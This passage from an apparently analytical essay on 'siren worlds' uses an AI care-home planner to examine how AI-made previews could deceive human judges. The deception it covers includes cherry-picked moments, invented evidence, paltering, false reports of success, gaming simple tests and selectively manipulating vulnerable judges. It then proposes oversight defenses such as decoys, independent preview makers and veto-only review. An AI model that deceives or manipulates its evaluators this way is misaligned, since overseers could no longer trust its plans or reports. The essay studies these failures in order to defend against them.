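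Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. This suggests that the models' errors are light-tailed too. But the team thinks these errors are probably not independent of real value, so the reassuring theorem may not apply. A human judge's errors could also have heavier tails than a reward model's. If so, most previews might mislead Ruth only slightly, while a very rare one overwhelms her judgement.

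Suppose that one home in 1,000 is a siren that always gets the top score but is worth −10. The other homes follow the original model, with both variances equal to 1.

| Homes compared | Chance that at least one is a siren | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.5 |

The developer does best by comparing about 30 homes. This supports Armstrong's advice to limit the search, but nobody knows how common sirens are, so nobody can calculate the right number for a real search.

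A limited search also offers little protection if an adversary chooses what to show. Suppose there are no sirens, and Ruth approves any home with an apparent value of at least 2. About 79 of 1,000 homes will pass, with an average real value of 1.3. A planner that chose among them at random would be following Armstrong's advice. A hostile planner that knew their real values would choose the worst, worth about −0.5, and one that could design a home from scratch could do much more harm.

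### Objections to the argument

Several commenters on Armstrong's essay doubted that marketing worlds would arise by accident, because the things people value tend to go together. An AI asked for a fast, efficient car will not design one shaped like a brick, even if nobody mentions aerodynamics. A care home with enough staff will probably be safer, friendlier and cleaner, so a plan that does well on many checks may well be good in ways nobody checked.

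Armstrong replied that a marketing world is optimised to persuade people to choose it. If the appearance of freedom persuades them better than freedom does, the search will favour the appearance. The more control an AI has over how people look and behave, the easier that appearance is to produce. The objection is therefore fairly strong for a planner that only sets rotas and menus, and weaker for one that also runs Leonard, Nora's mechanical friend, and can have him praise the home to visitors.

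Other comments suggest that the danger is greater than Armstrong thought. An AI that is well designed except for one serious mistake in its values might produce a world that looks good but is as bad as a siren world. Such AIs are probably more common than perfect ones, so choosing at random among acceptable worlds would often fail. The inspection could also do harm before anyone gives a verdict. In one commenter's example, an inspector looks at a predicted street and sees a billboard with a persuasive argument for building a dangerous AI, along with instructions. The inspector builds it, and their verdict no longer matters. A written description could contain the same instructions.

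Another commenter asked why the search should be more powerful than the process that evaluates what it finds. The question is useful for developers because Ruth would be much harder to fool if she had help as capable as the planner. Years later, another reader asked whether the real lesson was to model people's uncertainty about their own values more carefully. Armstrong largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

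### Choosing which hours the judge sees

A preview can mislead even when everything it shows is accurate. Suppose residents' hourly moods in a home average −1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner shows Ruth only the ten best of a day's 720 resident-hours, those ten will average about +1.5. Even if the planner forecast each of those hours accurately, Ruth would think a miserable home was pleasant.

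AI systems trained on human approval have learned a similar kind of selection in text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per answer to judge whether it was right. Training made the answers more convincing but barely more accurate. With one of the two reward models used, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The model had learned to select evidence that supported its answers and sometimes to invent evidence.

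In a programming task, the reward simulated evaluators who mostly ran a few simple tests. Without being told to mislead people, the model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. A care planner could similarly learn to run a home well at the times when judges usually look.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that training on approval increased user satisfaction but led to more paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. On questions about politics, paltering rose by about 4% and empty rhetoric by 6%. These increases are modest, but a preview consists almost entirely of selected moments, so it offers more opportunity for paltering than a short answer does.

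A planner can also hide problems that the viewer can't check. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Similarly, a planner could show Ruth a nurse who assures her that the night bell works when it doesn't.

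### Making the hours look better

The maker can also change what happens in an hour, for example by giving every nurse endless patience. Evidence from text suggests that pressure to persuade encourages fabrication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), language models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. Training rewarded the prosecutors almost entirely for how far the juror moved towards conviction. With a juror who was hard to persuade, a prosecutor invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards.

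Prosecutors trained against the stubborn juror invented evidence more often than those trained against a neutral one. Training the maker of a preview against sceptical judges may therefore teach it to lie more. Asking the maker whether its scenes are accurate may not help, because the prosecutors sometimes failed to recognise their own inventions, and they got worse at recognising them during training.

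A realistic picture could make an invented detail stay in memory longer. *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* cites many studies in which greater immersion improved people's memory of a virtual scene. This helps when the scene is accurate, but Ruth may remember the patient nurse just as well, and she couldn't tell from the memory that the nurse's patience was the software's error.

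*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok, 2024) found that AI-edited images and videos can also implant false memories of past events. It describes someone who uses AI to make a picture of an event more cheerful, forgets the edit, and later remembers the event as happier than it was. A developer might innocently give Ruth a short film of her week to refresh her memory before she decides. If an AI has edited the film and filled the empty chairs at lunch, she may remember eating at a full table.

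Written descriptions can also create false memories. In *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news*, participants read true and invented news stories and reported whether they remembered the events. About 23% reported a clear or vague memory of at least one invented event. A judge who only reads about a home could likewise remember a reassuring fact that was never on the page. That judge can reread the page to check, but a judge who experienced a preview would need a recording of all of it.

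The Zurich experiment on the Hyperloop is the most direct comparison of persuasion by text and by virtual reality. The virtual ride won more support than reading did, even when both presented arguments against the project, though part of its advantage may have come from leaving out accidents. In other comparisons, the dementia video greatly changed people's choices, but 360-degree videos of a street redesign made no measurable difference. There is little basis for assuming that immersion always persuades better than text, or that its effect is the same after a week as after a few minutes.

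### Changing the judge's mind

A preview can also influence Ruth through the people she meets in it. Armstrong imagines a siren world that seems strange at first, but where the visitor gradually learns about their own values and gets an answer to each doubt as it arises. In the care home, Leonard could listen to Ruth's worries about the locked door and have a good answer to every one.

AI systems are already very good at this kind of conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. In text conversations about British policy, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control conversation, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters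 did. In another experiment, AI raised much more money for a charity than professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 when limited to human speed and message length. With those limits, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. People also had trouble telling when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

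This is worrying for descriptions because a long, confident page about a care home can contain dozens of claims, and a judge may find it persuasive whether or not they are true. A simulated nurse who speaks at a normal pace can't make claims as quickly, but she has a whole week to make them. The page's claims are also easier for someone else to check because they are in writing.

Persuasion has much less effect when the topic rarely comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation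 moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much.

One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people in the stealth group. This would not happen in a preview, because Ruth is there to think about the home and everything she sees concerns it. In a side experiment closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later.

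An AI may also adapt its approach to the judge. Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of simulated users were open to manipulation, a chatbot could learn to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. On a panel of 100 judges, such a planner might treat 98 honestly and manipulate the other two. Two votes would hardly affect most majority decisions, but they could decide a close one. A developer who checked a few previews would probably see only honest ones.

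Larger models aren't reliably safer. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three settings adapted from that study. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when playing a therapist, but more when giving general advice or answering political questions. Most standard safety tests didn't predict which models would exploit users, so a good safety score is weak evidence that a planner will treat its judges honestly.

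The effect of tailoring a message to a person is less clear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting studies. One found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another found only small effects. But a preview can be tailored in ways a message can't. For example, if the planner knows that Ruth sings, the preview might include a choir in every home she visits to win her approval.

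Ruth may not notice if someone changes her answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many praised the answer they had turned down. The topics were unfamiliar and the stakes were low, so Ruth would probably be more alert after a week in a care home. But if the planner wrote up her verdict for her to sign, she might well defend reasons that weren't hers.

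### Separating the maker from the planner

The planner should not make its own preview, for the same reason that Liang and colleagues kept their forecasts separate from the chatbot. A separate company could build the preview from the planner's rota, budget and rules. One of Armstrong's commenters similarly suggested that designs should come in an open format that inspectors and other AIs could examine. Inspectors with access to the design could see that Leonard is a machine, however human he seems.

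Separation fails if the preview's maker still gains from approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes language models trained to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception. If preview companies compete for work and developers hire the ones whose previews tend to pass, companies that make flattering previews will get more work, even if none of them intends to deceive. A regulator could assign companies at random and pay them the same whatever the verdict, with a bonus when the real home matches the preview.

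Training can make the maker somewhat more honest. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for unacceptable ones. Williams and colleagues used another AI to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

### Letting the judge choose the hours

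If Ruth chooses the hours herself, the planner can't simply show her the best ones. But a model can learn to exploit judges' habits. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programmers who evaluated the model wrote their own tests, but the model had learned in training to pass the simple tests that people tend to write. Similarly, if most judges ask to see breakfast, the planner will learn to make that part of the day especially good.

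A random draw is harder to anticipate. In the home where hourly moods average −1, ten randomly drawn resident-hours would also average −1, with a standard error of about 0.3. The developer should make the draw after the planner has fixed its plan and the forecast is complete. Ruth could then add hours that worry her, but the developer would still have to stage rare events separately.

### Decoys

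A developer can estimate how often previews fool judges by mixing in decoys, which are previews of homes with known faults. Judges would know that some previews are decoys, but not which ones. If they approve three out of ten decoys, the estimated rate of false approval is 30%, although with so few decoys the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. If they reject all 50 out of 50 decoys, the rate for faults like these is probably below 6%. Testing 50 decoys would take 50 simulated weeks, but several judges could divide them up.

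The secret swaps in Wu's experiment worked in much the same way. Without them, the raters' fluent explanations would have suggested that they knew what they had chosen. The study also gives a reason not to simply replace human judges with AI. Of fifteen language models given the same kind of task, nine almost always noticed when someone calmly attributed the wrong choice to them. But when someone pressured the models to change their minds, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

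Decoys measure how well judges find faults that the developer has planted, but faults that have survived a search for approval may be much harder to find. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that was nearly perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and found that it did no better than chance on a model that had learned to mislead people by itself. A developer should therefore treat the result from decoys as a lower limit on the rate of false approval. The developer could make some decoys harder to detect by training an AI to win approval for a bad home and showing judges the results.

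### Waiting before the verdict

Much of the effect of persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Waiting a few weeks may not be enough, because about 60% of the effect in the social media experiment remained after three weeks. Ruth would also need to avoid the planner while she waited, since another conversation could renew the effect.

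While Ruth waits, she will forget true things as well as false ones, and she may become more open to suggestion. *Why do prospective and retrospective measures of maltreatment differ?*, a review of research on memory, explains that people can confuse their own memories with information from others, and that misleading or repeated questions can create false memories. Ruth should therefore write down what she saw in her own words as soon as she leaves, before anyone questions her.

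The judge should also be free to talk honestly about the preview. In *The impact of lying about a traumatic virtual reality experience on memory*, people who falsely denied details of a virtual plane crash later remembered it less well, though this may have been due to chance. A developer who makes judges lie to keep a preview secret might weaken the memories their verdict depends on.

Someone other than the planner should keep Ruth's notes and hourly ratings. When she returns months later, she can read them before she decides. If her notes describe four lonely days but she remembers a friendly week, the developer has good reason to look into what happened in between.

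### A preview that can only say no

The developer could also limit what a successful manipulation can achieve. One group of judges would first read a description of the plan, checked by people who don't work for the planner. If they reject the plan, the process ends, so a manipulative preview can't reverse their decision. If they approve it, a different group goes through the preview and can still reject the plan.

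In the first section's invented figures, 71% of the specifications approved after the charming preview were sound, compared with 77% of those approved after a description. The same preview improves the result if it is used only as a veto and the two groups make their mistakes independently.

| Preview used as a veto after a description | Sound, approved | Faulty, approved | Sound share of those approved |
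|---|---|---|---|
| Charms many judges | 54 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 85% |
| Wins over every judge | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 77% |
| Unsettles many judges | 32 of 60 | 3 of 40 | 91% |

Even a perfect siren, which wins over every judge, leaves the developer no worse off than with the description alone. However, an unsettling preview blocks nearly half of the sound specifications. That may be too many for a single care home, where a bad plan can be corrected later, but it may be acceptable for an AI that people could not switch off afterwards.

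The veto protects against a planner that seeks approval for its plan. If the planner also makes the previews of competing plans, it could win by making the homes in them frightening, which is another reason to have someone else make the previews. The veto also doesn't help with Armstrong's billboard, because an argument that persuades a judge to do something dangerous can work whether or not the judge approves the plan. The developer could reduce that risk by letting judges pass on only one bit while they are still under the preview's influence, and by having people who haven't seen the preview review the judges' notes before anyone acts on them.
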